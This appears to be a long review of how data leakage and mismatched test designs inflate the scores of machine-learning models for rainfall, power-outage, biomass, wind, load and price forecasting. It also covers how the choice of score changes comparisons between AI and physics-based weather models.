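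The date-only model did so well on the random split because about 80% of the other stations' records for each test day were in the training set. A decision tree can isolate a single date on which most stations were wet and predict rain at a station whose record was held out. To check this explanation, the researchers gave a date-only model the average rainfall at all the other stations on the day it had to predict. Its AUC on the later years rose from 0.849 to 0.921.

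On the stricter test, models that used recent rainfall still had a skill score of 0.074 against climatology for the next day, but no skill beyond two days ahead. The score rose to 0.091 when the researchers removed the station and the year from the inputs, so these inputs, which help a model recognise neighbours on a random split, were making the real forecast worse. It rose to 0.131 when they added the current day's rainfall at other stations. Using readings from neighbouring stations is valid if the forecaster would have them in time.

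### Eight kinds of leakage

Test information can reach a model by routes other than shared neighbours. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers, each describing errors in machine-learning research in its own field. All 22 reported data leakage, and together they covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors into eight types. The table illustrates these with examples from climate and energy that are not taken from their paper.

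| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a solar forecast on the days used to fit it |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling gaps in the training years with averages that include the test years |
| Choosing inputs using all the data | Keeping whichever ocean indices best match rainfall over the whole record |
| Duplicate records | The same satellite scene in both sets |
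| Inputs that the user would not have | Predicting power cuts from the number of repair crews sent out |
| Training on data from after the test period | Training on 2023 and testing on 2018 |
| Training and test records that are not independent | The same windy hour at two neighbouring wind farms, one in each set |
| A test sample that does not represent the claim | Testing in one country and claiming the result for a continent |

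Only one of the 17 fields, satellite imaging, is close to climate research. A 2019 review of that field found non-independent training and test data in all 17 papers it examined. Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The additions include one paper on sustainable energy, whose model used inputs that its users would not have, and three in ecology, whose test samples were unrepresentative. Much of the list covers medicine and biology, and it has no entries for weather forecasting or climate modelling.

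These totals therefore don't show how common leakage is in climate research. They also can't give a rate for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported errors. They describe their count as a lower bound. Their case study shows how much leakage can affect a comparison with a baseline. Several papers had claimed that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

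Careful researchers can still leak information while preparing their data. Furtado and colleagues give the example of removing the long-term trend from monthly temperatures. If the test period is 2011 to 2024, a trend fitted to the whole record from 1940 includes the warming of the test years, so subtracting it makes those years look much cooler than subtracting a trend fitted only up to 2010. Furtado and colleagues recommend splitting the data first, then calculating trends, averages and scaling factors from the training data alone. Energy forecasters can make similar mistakes by misreading timestamps or by decomposing a whole series into trend and cycles before splitting it.

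Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception to the rule about independence. Dependence between training and test data is not leakage if the claim is about a situation with the same dependence. For example, if a model will always be used within a few kilometres of a measurement, it is fair to test it within a few kilometres of one.

### Predicting power cuts in the next storm

Electricity companies want to know before a storm where customers will lose power, so they can send repair crews there. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Yamil Essus, Ranga Raju Vatsavai and Benjamin Rachunok tested how well machine learning can predict this, using county records for 13 states on the US East Coast from 2018 to 2023. They flagged a county whenever its outages rose more than three standard deviations above its average over a one-year window. They then kept every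 date with at least 40 flagged counties, rather than picking famous storms. This left 28 dates: six hurricanes, eight winter storms and 14 others, mostly thunderstorms and tornadoes.

They used the same type of model, a sequence of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and changed only the inputs and the test. For the random split, they held back 20% of the county records and repeated this 20 times. For the leave-one-state-out test, they trained on 12 states and tested on the thirteenth. For the leave-one-event-out test, they trained on 27 dates and tested on the remaining one, which comes closest to the situation of a power company before a storm. The table gives the mean absolute error in the predicted number of customers without power per county.

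| Inputs | Random split | New state | New event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 weather | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| ERA5 weather and tree cover | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Prithvi WxC | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

With ERA5 weather alone, the error was 21% higher in a new state than on the random split, and 53% higher for a new event. On a random split, a model can learn how severe a storm was from a neighboring county, which is impossible when the whole storm is missing from the training data.

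The random split also made the wrong inputs look best. Prithvi WxC, a large neural network that NASA and IBM trained on decades of global weather, condenses the weather at each place into 2,560 numbers. Models that used those numbers had the lowest error on the random split but by far the highest for new events, where the error nearly doubled. Essus and colleagues suspect that so many inputs led the models to overfit, that is, to learn details of the 27 training events that did not apply to other events.

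Leakage does not always change the ranking of models. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) maps fine-particle air pollution from a network of sensors. Holding back whole areas for testing raised one model's error from 0.41 to 0.53 but did not change the conclusions about which models did better. A reader can't know whether a ranking will change until someone runs the stricter test.

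Models that predict the number of customers without power do worse in a new state partly because county populations differ. A suburban county in New Jersey may have ten times the population of a rural one in South Carolina, so a model can reduce its error by learning to identify the county, which doesn't help in a new state. When Essus and colleagues predicted the share of customers without power instead, the error with ERA5 weather barely changed, from 6.0% of customers on the random split to 6.1% in a new state, but it still rose to 7.8% for a new event. The averages for new states call for some caution because they give Delaware, with three counties, as much weight as Florida, with 67.

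Essus and colleagues also compared every model with a null model that gives the same prediction for every county. No set of inputs predicted the number of customers meaningfully better than the null model on new events. When the models predicted the share of customers instead, only hurricanes were consistently predictable. Results varied in new states, and the trained models were consistently worse than the null model in Delaware and Massachusetts.

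But this null model is harder to beat than it sounds, because it predicts the average of the test set itself, which no forecaster could know in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm cuts power to 10% of customers in one county and 14% in another. The null model predicts 12% for both and is wrong by 2 percentage points in each. A trained model that predicts 7% and 11% ranks the counties correctly but loses to the null model because it is wrong by 3 points in each. If earlier storms had cut power to 4% of customers on average, a null model based on them would be wrong by 8 points on average, and the trained model would beat it easily.

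An outage model that loses to the null model may therefore still be useful, and the wins over the null model on hurricanes are more impressive than they look. The increase in error from the random split to the new events does not depend on the null model.

The test on new events was still too easy in other ways. The weather inputs came from reanalysis, while a company would have to rely on a forecast. The models tested on early storms were also trained on later ones. Two of the 28 dates, 20 and 22 June 2019, may belong to the same spell of bad weather.

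Stricter tests don't always give poor results. Essus and colleagues summarise six earlier lines of outage research. Three used random splits, but the highest reported score, an R-squared of up to 0.8, came from a group that left out one storm at a time. That group had data on 373 storms in selected parts of Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire. It predicted the logarithm of the number of customers, so some of the score may reflect lasting differences in population between places. Still, 28 dates spread over a whole coast are a small sample, and more storms from one area might well produce a better model for that area.

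### Forest carbon in central Africa

Ecologists had argued about random splits for years before the outage study, mostly in evaluating maps. In a typical project, researchers measure something at scattered sites, train a model to predict it from satellite images and climate data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. To estimate the map's accuracy, they often use cross-validation, in which they divide the measurements into several parts, or folds, and test on each fold a model trained on the others.

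The best-known warning comes from Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Maps of biomass, here the weight of living trees, help estimate how much carbon forests store. Two leading maps of tropical forests had good test scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, so Ploton and colleagues suspected that the tests were flawed. They assembled logging companies' inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries and trained a random forest to predict biomass in one-kilometre squares from 36 satellite and environmental variables.

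With random folds, the R-squared (here the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass) was 0.53, and the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. But biomass in the region is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km. When Ploton and colleagues grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held back a whole cluster at a time, the R-squared fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Always predicting the average of the training data gave an error of 82 tonnes. A mapmaker could use that null model, and the random forest's error was only about 5% lower.

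They then tested one square at a time and removed all training data within a chosen distance of it. The R-squared was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km. They discarded test squares whose conditions no longer fell within the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar climates cannot explain the drop.

Ploton and colleagues also gave a random forest only the coordinates of each square, and it did about as well as the full model at every distance. The full model had mainly used the satellite and climate variables to identify a square's location, which the researchers could predict from those variables to within about 25 km. They found much the same in a published world map of nematode worms, where the full model had an R-squared of 0.86 and coordinates alone gave 0.80.

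The results of *CityRep* (2026), a benchmark for predicting features of cities, fit this explanation. Random splits inflated scores most for densely sampled quantities, such as population and land surface temperature. On these quantities, the inflation was especially large for models that take coordinates as inputs.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

Many ecologists concluded that they should always keep training and test sites far apart, a practice known as spatial cross-validation. A year after the biomass study, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that this can be just as misleading, because it can make a map look less accurate than it is.

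Their argument starts from what the accuracy of a map means, which is the average error over all the places on it. Many of those places may be close to a measurement, where the model does well. A test that uses only distant sites leaves them out. Let $e(d)$ be the model's typical error at distance $d$ from the nearest training site, and $p(d)$ the share of the map at that distance. Then

$$\text{average error of the map} = \sum_d p(d)\,e(d)$$

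Any cross-validation estimates a map's average error from test sites, which may be closer to the training data, or farther from it, than most of the map is. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that the error is 40 tonnes per hectare near a measurement and 80 far from one. If the measurements are spread evenly and 90% of the map is near one, the true average error is 44. If they are bunched together and only 20% of the map is near one, it is 72. In both cases a random split gives about 40, since most test sites have close neighbours, and a spatial split gives about 80. The random split is therefore nearly right for the even layout but far too optimistic for the bunched one. The spatial split is too pessimistic for both, though only slightly for the bunched layout.

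Wadoux and colleagues tested this on a biomass map of part of the Amazon, about 930 by 1,640 km. They treated the map as the truth so that they could calculate the real error everywhere. They drew 500 sites in a regular, random or clustered layout, trained a random forest on them, and estimated its error by each method, repeating this 500 times for each layout. Random cross-validation was almost unbiased for the regular and random layouts, and too optimistic for the clustered one. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation were too pessimistic for all three.

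They prefer to choose new test sites at random from the whole map and measure them. Because the sites are random, their average squared error is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map, however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other. But the fieldwork is often too expensive for a map of a continent.

The "true" biomass map in the Amazon experiment is the output of a model based partly on satellite images. Some of the 28 inputs came from the same satellite instruments, so biomass may have been unusually easy to predict, which weakens the experiment as evidence about real forests. Wadoux and colleagues answer that their comparison needs only a map with a realistic spatial structure, which seems right for a question about testing methods.

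The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Both found that random cross-validation is too optimistic when measurements are clustered, and the African inventories were heavily clustered in logging concessions with large gaps between them. The reply therefore does not justify using the score of 0.53 to measure how well the model predicts unsampled forest. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that several later studies have still cited the reply to justify random splits.

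### Matching the test to the use

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with two more layouts, one that missed some areas and one in which all the training sites lay outside the region to be mapped. They also added a method that chooses the folds so that the distances from test sites to training sites match the distances from the map's squares to the measurements. When the sites are spread at random, the method comes close to a random split, and when they are clustered, it holds out larger areas for testing. It estimated the error reliably in every layout except the new region, where even the spatial split was too optimistic, because rearranging the available data cannot imitate conditions that the data do not contain. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped to develop the method, so they are not neutral judges of it.

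A test has to match more than distance. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany from 503 monitoring stations. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies most and is hardest to predict. Most of the map is countryside, so ordinary cross-validation mostly measures error in the wrong places. Brenning and Suesse gave rural test results more weight, so that the test had the same mix of population density, terrain and distance as the whole country. Their error estimates were typically 15 to 35% lower than those from other methods.

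In this case, a random split probably made the model look worse than it was. Nobody knows the true error across Germany, so the evidence that the weighted estimate is closer to it comes from simulations, where the method was almost unbiased. The weighted estimate also relied heavily on a few rural stations, so the 503 stations carried about as much information as 63 equally weighted ones.

The right split depends on what the model is for.

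| Use of the model | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Mapping between measurements spread evenly or at random | Random split |
| Mapping from clustered or unrepresentative measurements | New randomly chosen test sites, or else folds or weights that match the map |
| Predicting for a region without measurements | Leave out whole regions |
| Forecasting at existing stations | Train on earlier years, test on later ones |
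| Forecasting at new sites | Leave out the sites and the later years together |
| Predicting the effects of the next storm | Leave out whole storms |

For tests on later years, Furtado and colleagues recommend unbroken blocks of time separated by a gap that is long compared with the weather or climate pattern being studied. *RainCheck* left a five-year gap. Stricter splits leave fewer independent tests. Essus and colleagues, for example, had thousands of county records but only six hurricanes.

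The defence of random splits applies only to maps of a single period, but most weather and energy tasks are forecasts. A rainfall forecaster does not have tomorrow's readings from a neighbouring station, and an electricity company has no damage reports from a storm that has not arrived. A random split is therefore wrong for forecasting, however evenly the stations are spread. Developers of AI weather models generally avoid this error by testing on later years, as the first WeatherBench did, so copying from neighbouring hours cannot explain their gains over physics-based models.

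## Future information in energy forecasting tests

Testing on later dates stops a model from copying neighbouring data points, but future information can still enter its inputs. Researchers test forecasts on a finished archive, which includes measurements, corrections and weather forecasts that an operator forecasting tomorrow's wind power would not yet have. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that leakage happens more easily in forecasting than in other machine-learning tasks and can be harder to avoid. Forecasters regularly retrain their models as new values arrive, so test data routinely become training data, and outsiders find it difficult to check that this happened in the right order.

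Tests of wind, solar, load and price forecasts can suffer from several kinds of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued. Researchers may process a whole series before splitting it into training and test sets, use weather forecasts that were not yet available at the time of prediction, or replace forecasts with records compiled afterwards.

### Decomposing the whole series

Wind power combines slow swings over several days with rapid fluctuations within the hour. Many forecasters therefore first decompose the time series into simpler series that add up to the original. They then predict each component separately and add up the predictions, or give all the components to one model as inputs. The idea is reasonable because a smooth curve is easier to extend than a jagged one.

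The trouble starts when researchers decompose the whole series first and divide it into training and test data afterwards. A very simple decomposition shows why. Let $x_t$ be the value at hour $t$, and let the smooth component be the average of each value and its two neighbours:

$$m_t=\frac{x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}}{3}$$

Suppose the last two values are 10 and 12, and the smooth component at the latest hour is 13. The next value is then exactly

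$$x_{t+1}=3\times 13-10-12=17$$

A linear regression would learn the weights 3, −1 and −1 during training and make perfect forecasts on the test set, even if the series were dice rolls. Splitting the data by date doesn't prevent this, because the test inputs also contain the next value.

In real use, nobody can calculate the 13 until the next value arrives. The forecaster has to fill the gap with a guess $g$, and the regression then predicts

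$$3\times\frac{10+12+g}{3}-10-12=g$$

The model that looked perfect in the test simply returns the guess.

The methods forecasters use in practice are more complicated, but they also use both earlier and later values. Wavelet methods calculate each component as a weighted sum of the surrounding values. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) uses one such method to forecast visitor numbers and proves that the method's weights are symmetrical, so a value one step ahead counts as much as a value one step back.

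Empirical mode decomposition, which is popular in load and wind forecasting, joins all the peaks of a series with one smooth curve and all the troughs with another. It subtracts the midpoint of the two curves from the series and repeats this until the midpoint is close to zero. The remainder is the fastest component. The method removes that component from the series and starts again to find the next, slower one. The curves around any hour depend on the next peak and trough, which may not have happened yet.

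At the end of a record, a decomposition method has to estimate where the next turning points will be, so the components change when new data arrive. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (Niyogi, 2023) shows this for summer monsoon rainfall in India. Niyogi decomposed the record from 1871 to 1901 with a wavelet method, then added 1902 and 1903 one at a time. Each added year changed the component values for earlier years.

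### The same networks with and without the leak

Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured how much this leak improves test results. They used six datasets, covering wave height, wind speed, humidity, daily sunshine, air pressure and temperature. They trained a neural network on the first 75% of each record to predict the next value from the previous 12, then tested it on the rest.

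They then gave the network the components as extra inputs. In one version, they decomposed the whole record at once. In the other, they repeated the decomposition for every test forecast, using only the values up to that moment (causal decomposition). The table gives the mean squared errors for empirical mode decomposition and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

| Dataset | Persistence | Network alone | With whole-series components | With causal components |
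|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height (thousandths of m²) | 3.09 | about 2.7 | 0.57 | 4.17 |
| Wind speed (m²/s²) | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 1.98 |
| Humidity (squared percentage points) | 8.61 | 8.31 | 0.63 | 8.79 |
| Daily sunshine (kWh²/m⁴) | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 1.21 |
| Air pressure (Pa²) | 244 | 189 | 38 | 302 |
| Temperature (°C²) | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.079 |

The figure of 2.7 for wave height follows from the network's R-squared, because the printed error of 35.76 looks like a misprint.

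Whole-series decomposition appeared to cut the network's error by 62% to 92%. With causal decomposition, the error was higher than without any decomposition on all six datasets, and higher than that of persistence on five. A paper that used the whole series could therefore report a large gain for a method that would do worse in daily use than repeating the last value.

Other decomposition methods leaked even more future information. Jiang and colleagues applied singular spectrum analysis, which separates a series into its main recurring patterns, to the whole record, and the wind speed error fell from 1.54 to 0.004, with an R-squared of 0.9996. With causal decomposition, the error was 1.83. Across three decomposition methods and six datasets, causal components never improved on the network alone. Two other types of network gave the same result with empirical mode decomposition.

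Jiang and colleagues also added the components one at a time and found that most of the false gain came from the fastest one. This makes sense, because the fastest component reveals whether the series is about to turn up or down.

In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting*, Safari, Price and Chung (2020) predicted electricity demand in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan and the output of a 20-megawatt wind farm, both one hour ahead. A simple neural network had an average error of 1.18% on demand without decomposition. Decomposing the whole series reduced this to 0.58%. When they imitated real use by adding the test values one at a time and decomposing again after each, the error rose to 3.21%. For wind power, decomposing the whole series reduced the error by 61%, while the imitation of real use increased it by 41%.

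These experiments show how badly the usual procedure fails in practice, but they don't prove that decomposition is useless. In both, the researchers decomposed the whole training period at once, so the models learned from components that contained information from later values and then had to forecast without it. A fairer trial would also calculate the training components using only the values available up to each point in time.

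There are several ways to decompose a series for forecasting without using future data. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a study of load forecasting, decomposes all the data up to each forecast time and keeps only the last few points as inputs. *VMDNet* (2025), a method for forecasting electricity demand, decomposes each input window separately, so no component can depend on anything after the window ends. A window's components contain no information beyond its raw values, so they can help only by making patterns easier to learn. Each paper needs a causal test to show whether they do.

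### Ten years of warnings

Forecasters have known about the problem for at least a decade. In *On practical challenges of decomposition-based hybrid forecasting algorithms*, Wang and Wu (2016) warned that a few new data points can change the components of a wind or solar series so much that a model trained on the old ones no longer fits. They found that existing methods built on empirical mode decomposition could do worse than models without it. They presented this mainly as a practical difficulty and proposed a modified method that outperformed both in their tests.

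Later authors said more directly that the published scores were wrong. The 2021 load study called whole-series decomposition "incorrect and improper" and said most papers using decomposition had not done it properly. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) reviewed wind power models of this kind and concluded that existing studies usually use future data in the decomposition, which makes their performance look unrealistically high. Jiang and colleagues named several published examples. In one, a forecast of monthly rainfall, the researchers decomposed all 660 months together, then used the first 495 for training and the other 165 for testing.

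Some researchers now split the data before decomposing it, but if they decompose the test period in one piece, the components at each test hour still depend on later test hours.

Aldossary, Hewahi and Alasaadi (2023), in *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models*, describe the leak and criticise most of the earlier literature for it. They divide five years of hourly wind speeds from Saudi Arabia into training and test data, then decompose both. R-squared rises from 0.62 without decomposition to 0.995 with their full method for forecasts one hour ahead, and from 0.37 to 0.97 for forecasts five hours ahead. They mention a walk-forward technique, which moves through the test period step by step, but do not make clear whether they repeated the decomposition at each step.

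The same uncertainty affects much newer work. In *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast the output of two Chinese wind farms 15 to 45 minutes ahead. They split each of four one-month datasets by date before decomposing it, and state that the model received only observations available at the time of the forecast. At 15 minutes, their full method had a 67% lower error on average than the same type of network without decomposition, and R-squared rose from 0.967 to 0.997. Part of this gain comes from better tuning, since they tuned the full method automatically and the simpler network by hand.

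The 2026 paper doesn't make clear how the researchers calculated the components for the test period, which covers only about three days in each dataset. Gains of this size are common when the decomposition leaks, and Jiang and colleagues found none without a leak. This makes the 2026 result suspect but doesn't prove it wrong. The researchers could settle the question by running their whole procedure on random numbers, which it would appear to predict only if it leaked.

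### Forecasts not yet published

Models of electricity prices usually take forecasts of wind power, solar power and demand as inputs. Companies that sell these forecasts keep archives of old ones, so a researcher can reconstruct what traders knew before a past auction. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) shows how easily such a reconstruction can include information that traders did not yet have.

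Weather centres start their models at fixed times, often midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. UTC. A forecasting company converts the results into power and demand forecasts and labels each set, or run, with the time when the weather model started. But the weather model takes hours to finish, and the conversion takes more time. In the archive that Alfalah studied, the typical delay between the label and publication ranged from 2.8 to 6.7 hours, depending on the weather model. The company then kept updating a run for up to 2.7 more hours as later parts of the weather forecast arrived, and the archive keeps only the final values.

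Alfalah compared three rules for choosing a run:

- The naive rule takes the latest run whose label is earlier than the auction's closing time.
- The publication rule takes the latest run that the company had published by then.
- The finalisation rule takes the latest run that the company had also finished updating.

The naive rule is the easiest to apply because archives sort runs by label. Alfalah checked it on 128,656 runs for Great Britain from 2022 to 2026, covering ten weather-model configurations and two auctions. Both auctions close the day before delivery, the day-ahead auction at 9:50 a.m. and the first intraday auction at 5:30 p.m. For six configurations, the naive rule selected a run that had not yet been published on more than 99% of days for at least one of the auctions.

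Whether a test uses future information can depend on the season. The American GFS model's 6 a.m. run usually came out at about 9:33 UTC. In winter, British clocks show UTC, so traders had the run 17 minutes before the day-ahead auction closed. In summer the clocks are an hour ahead, so the auction closed at 8:50 UTC, before the run was out. The naive rule chose a GFS run that wasn't out yet on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. A researcher who checked only a few winter dates would have found almost nothing wrong. Choosing runs by publication time doesn't solve this if the researcher assumes that the auction closes at 9:50 UTC all year. With that mistake, the publication rule still chose a run that wasn't out yet on 98.9% of summer days.

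Delays also change over the years. The 6 a.m. run of ICON, the German weather service's model, typically took 2.68 hours to appear in late 2021 and 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026. In summer, the auction closes 2.83 hours after the run's labelled time, so traders could usually use this run in earlier summers, but in 2026 they had to fall back on the midnight run, which was six hours older. A model trained correctly on the earlier years would then have received older inputs than it had learned from. With the typical delay over the whole period, a trader who needed five minutes to prepare an order could not have used the 6 a.m. run in summer.

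### When newer forecasts are less accurate

An unpublished run is usually newer than the one traders had, so it ought to be more accurate. To test this, Alfalah compared the errors of the runs chosen by the naive and finalisation rules over 882 days from 2024 to 2026. If $\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}$ and $\text{MAE}_{\text{final}}$ are their mean absolute errors, the apparent gain is

$$G=\frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{final}}-\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{final}}}$$

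The gain ranged from −9% to +24%. The table gives some of the summer results and the share of summer days from 2022 to 2026 on which the naive rule selected an unpublished run.

| Forecast and weather model | Auction | Unpublished at closing | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, GFS | Day-ahead | 99.8% | 24.0% |
| Demand, ECMWF short-range | Day-ahead | 99.9% | 17.1% |
| Wind, ECMWF short-range | Day-ahead | 99.9% | 9.2% |
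| Wind, GFS | Day-ahead | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| Solar, GFS | Day-ahead | 99.8% | −0.3% |
| Demand, GFS | Intraday | 0.9% | −8.6% |

Leakage therefore doesn't always make inputs look better. For solar forecasts from GFS, the unpublished runs were no more accurate than those available to traders. The −9% result is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the company had published nearly all of those runs before the auction closed. It was still updating them, but a trader could have used some version. In the rows where almost every run was unpublished, the gain ranges from roughly zero to 24%.

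The large gains for demand arose because the company's demand forecasts varied in quality with the time of day. A six-hour difference in age should hardly matter, since being a whole day older makes a demand forecast only 1.5 to 3% less accurate. With GFS, the average error was 751 megawatts for the 6 a.m. run on the day before delivery, 787 for the noon run, 851 for the 6 p.m. run and 920 for the midnight run. For the day-ahead auction, the naive rule happened to select the best run of the day and the finalisation rule the worst. In the intraday auction in summer, the finalisation rule selected the better run. The same pattern appeared with three weather models, so Alfalah suspects a step in the company's own processing but has not identified it.

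Alfalah measured the accuracy of the inputs but did not train a price model or simulate trading, so the effect on a price model is unknown. The percentages come from one company's archive and one country. But the faults come from ordinary features of archives and clocks, and researchers can check for them before training, using only the timestamps. Alfalah recommends that papers report how often the naive rule would have chosen a different run.

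Few price studies give enough detail to judge whether their tests used future information. Alfalah notes that the benchmark in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* supplies one forecast of load and generation per delivery day, but its test procedure does not specify when that forecast became available. Narajewski and Ziel were more careful in their 2020 study of intraday prices. They fixed the forecast time at three and a quarter hours before delivery, allowed for a 15-minute delay in one input, and left out another because it appears two months late.

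### Revised records

Measurements of past generation and demand also change after publication. Alfalah downloaded the British figures on 1 June 2026 and again on 7 October. The wind figures had changed for each of the 32 days before the first download, typically by 0.9%. The demand figures for the same period had changed by 0.2 to 0.3%. The solar figures had changed for only 13 of those days, but typically by 4.4%. Auction prices had not changed.

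Revised figures are a good record of what happened, so it makes sense to score forecasts against them. Future information leaks in when a researcher also uses them as inputs, because the forecaster had only the first version at the time. Economists had already encountered this problem with national statistics. Alfalah cites 2002 work by Stark and Croushore showing that tests on revised data can make forecast errors deceptively low.

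Revisions to the British data probably have little effect for wind and demand, but nobody can measure the effect fully because the archive overwrites old values. Comparing two downloads misses any correction made in the first hours after publication. Publication delays may matter more for forecasts of the next hour. When Alfalah checked, the latest wind figure covered a half-hour that had ended about 1.3 hours earlier. A test that gives a model the current half-hour's national wind output therefore uses data that a trader relying on this archive would not have. Persistence also looks better if it can repeat a value that had not yet been published. The right delay depends on who will use the forecast, since a wind farm's owner can read its own meters.

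### Reanalysis in place of weather forecasts

Old weather forecasts can be hard to obtain, so many researchers use reanalysis or measured weather for the hours they are predicting, as the outage study did. No operator could do this, because those data don't exist yet when the forecast is made.

There is a good case for this design when the aim is only to compare models. R²Energy, a 2026 benchmark for renewable power forecasts by Sheng and colleagues, uses reanalysis in place of weather forecasts so that every model has identical inputs. Alfalah, who is otherwise strict about timing, considers this appropriate for that purpose. If each team used its own weather forecasts, a better score might only reflect better weather forecasts. Reanalysis removes that difference, so the scores measure how well each model converts weather into power.

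The comparison says much less about the errors to expect in practice. Suppose that a model's own conversion error is $E_c$, that errors in the weather forecast add $E_w$, and that the two are independent. The total root mean squared error is then

$$E=\sqrt{E_c^2+E_w^2}$$

In an invented example, model A has a conversion error of 4% of a wind farm's capacity and model B has one of 6%, while weather forecasts add an independent error of 10% to both. With reanalysis, A's error is a third smaller than B's. With real forecasts, the total errors are 10.8% and 11.7%, so A's is only 8% smaller. The comparison with a simple baseline changes even more. If persistence has an error of 12%, A's skill score falls from 0.67 with reanalysis to 0.10 with real forecasts, because persistence uses no weather forecast and its error is the same in both tests.

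In this example A stays ahead, but the ranking can change if one model is more sensitive to errors in the weather forecast. Over much of a turbine's range, power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too high gives a power forecast about 33% too high. A model trained on old forecasts can learn how much weight to give them, which a model trained only on actual weather can't.

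Some papers do not make clear whether their models forecast future output. Alkhrissat, Abed and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid computational intelligence framework for accurate wind power forecasting*, report an R-squared of 0.984 for a model whose inputs are hourly measurements such as wind speed at 100 metres, gusts and temperature. Their description of the data and inputs gives no lead time, the interval between a forecast and the hour it applies to. If the weather and power data come from the same hour, the model estimates a wind farm's output from weather that is already known. Such a model could help an owner notice a faulty turbine, but its score would not show how well anyone can predict tomorrow's output.

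The solar study in Porto avoided this problem by using forecast weather as its input, so its reported errors include those of the weather forecast.

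## How the choice of score changes the ranking of weather models

Developers of the leading AI weather models avoid most of the faults found in energy forecasting studies because they use a strong baseline and test on years after the training period. But researchers who score the same forecasts differently disagree about which model is better, especially for extreme weather.

### GraphCast and GenCast against ECMWF

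GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, gives a single forecast for each place and time. ECMWF's nearest equivalent is HRES, the high-resolution forecast from its physics-based model. *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast and with Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. At 702 times during 2020, all three started from the same estimate of the current weather and forecast temperature and wind near the ground up to ten days ahead. Over all these forecasts, GraphCast had a significantly lower RMSE than HRES in every region and at every range.

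GenCast, a later DeepMind model, produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe a possible future. ECMWF runs a physics-based ensemble of 50. Forecasters turn an ensemble into probabilities by counting: if five of the 50 members exceed 40 °C, the chance of exceeding 40 °C is 10%. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an observed value $y$, it is

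$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The score is the members' average absolute error minus half the average distance between them, so it does not penalize an ensemble for spread that reflects real uncertainty. Lower scores are better. With one member, the score equals the absolute error.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, scored forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's CRPS was 17% lower (better) than that of ECMWF's ensemble. The CRPS of WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model, was 25% lower than the ensemble's.

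GenCast's lead also depends on the baseline. Weather services usually correct an ensemble statistically before they issue a forecast, because raw ensembles tend to be biased and too confident near the ground. Wessel and colleagues fitted a simple correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It improved ECMWF's ensemble by 14% and cut GenCast's lead over it from 17% to between 3 and 4%.

### Why squared error rewards smooth forecasts

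Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error. Suppose the possible outcomes have an average of $\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-Y)^2\big]=(x-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

The best choice is $x=\mu$, the average of everything that might happen, even if the average itself is an unlikely outcome.

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to one of two neighbouring towns and 10 to the other, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who guesses which town will get the stronger wind is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so the mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, which halves the mean squared error to 100, but it warns neither town of winds of 30.

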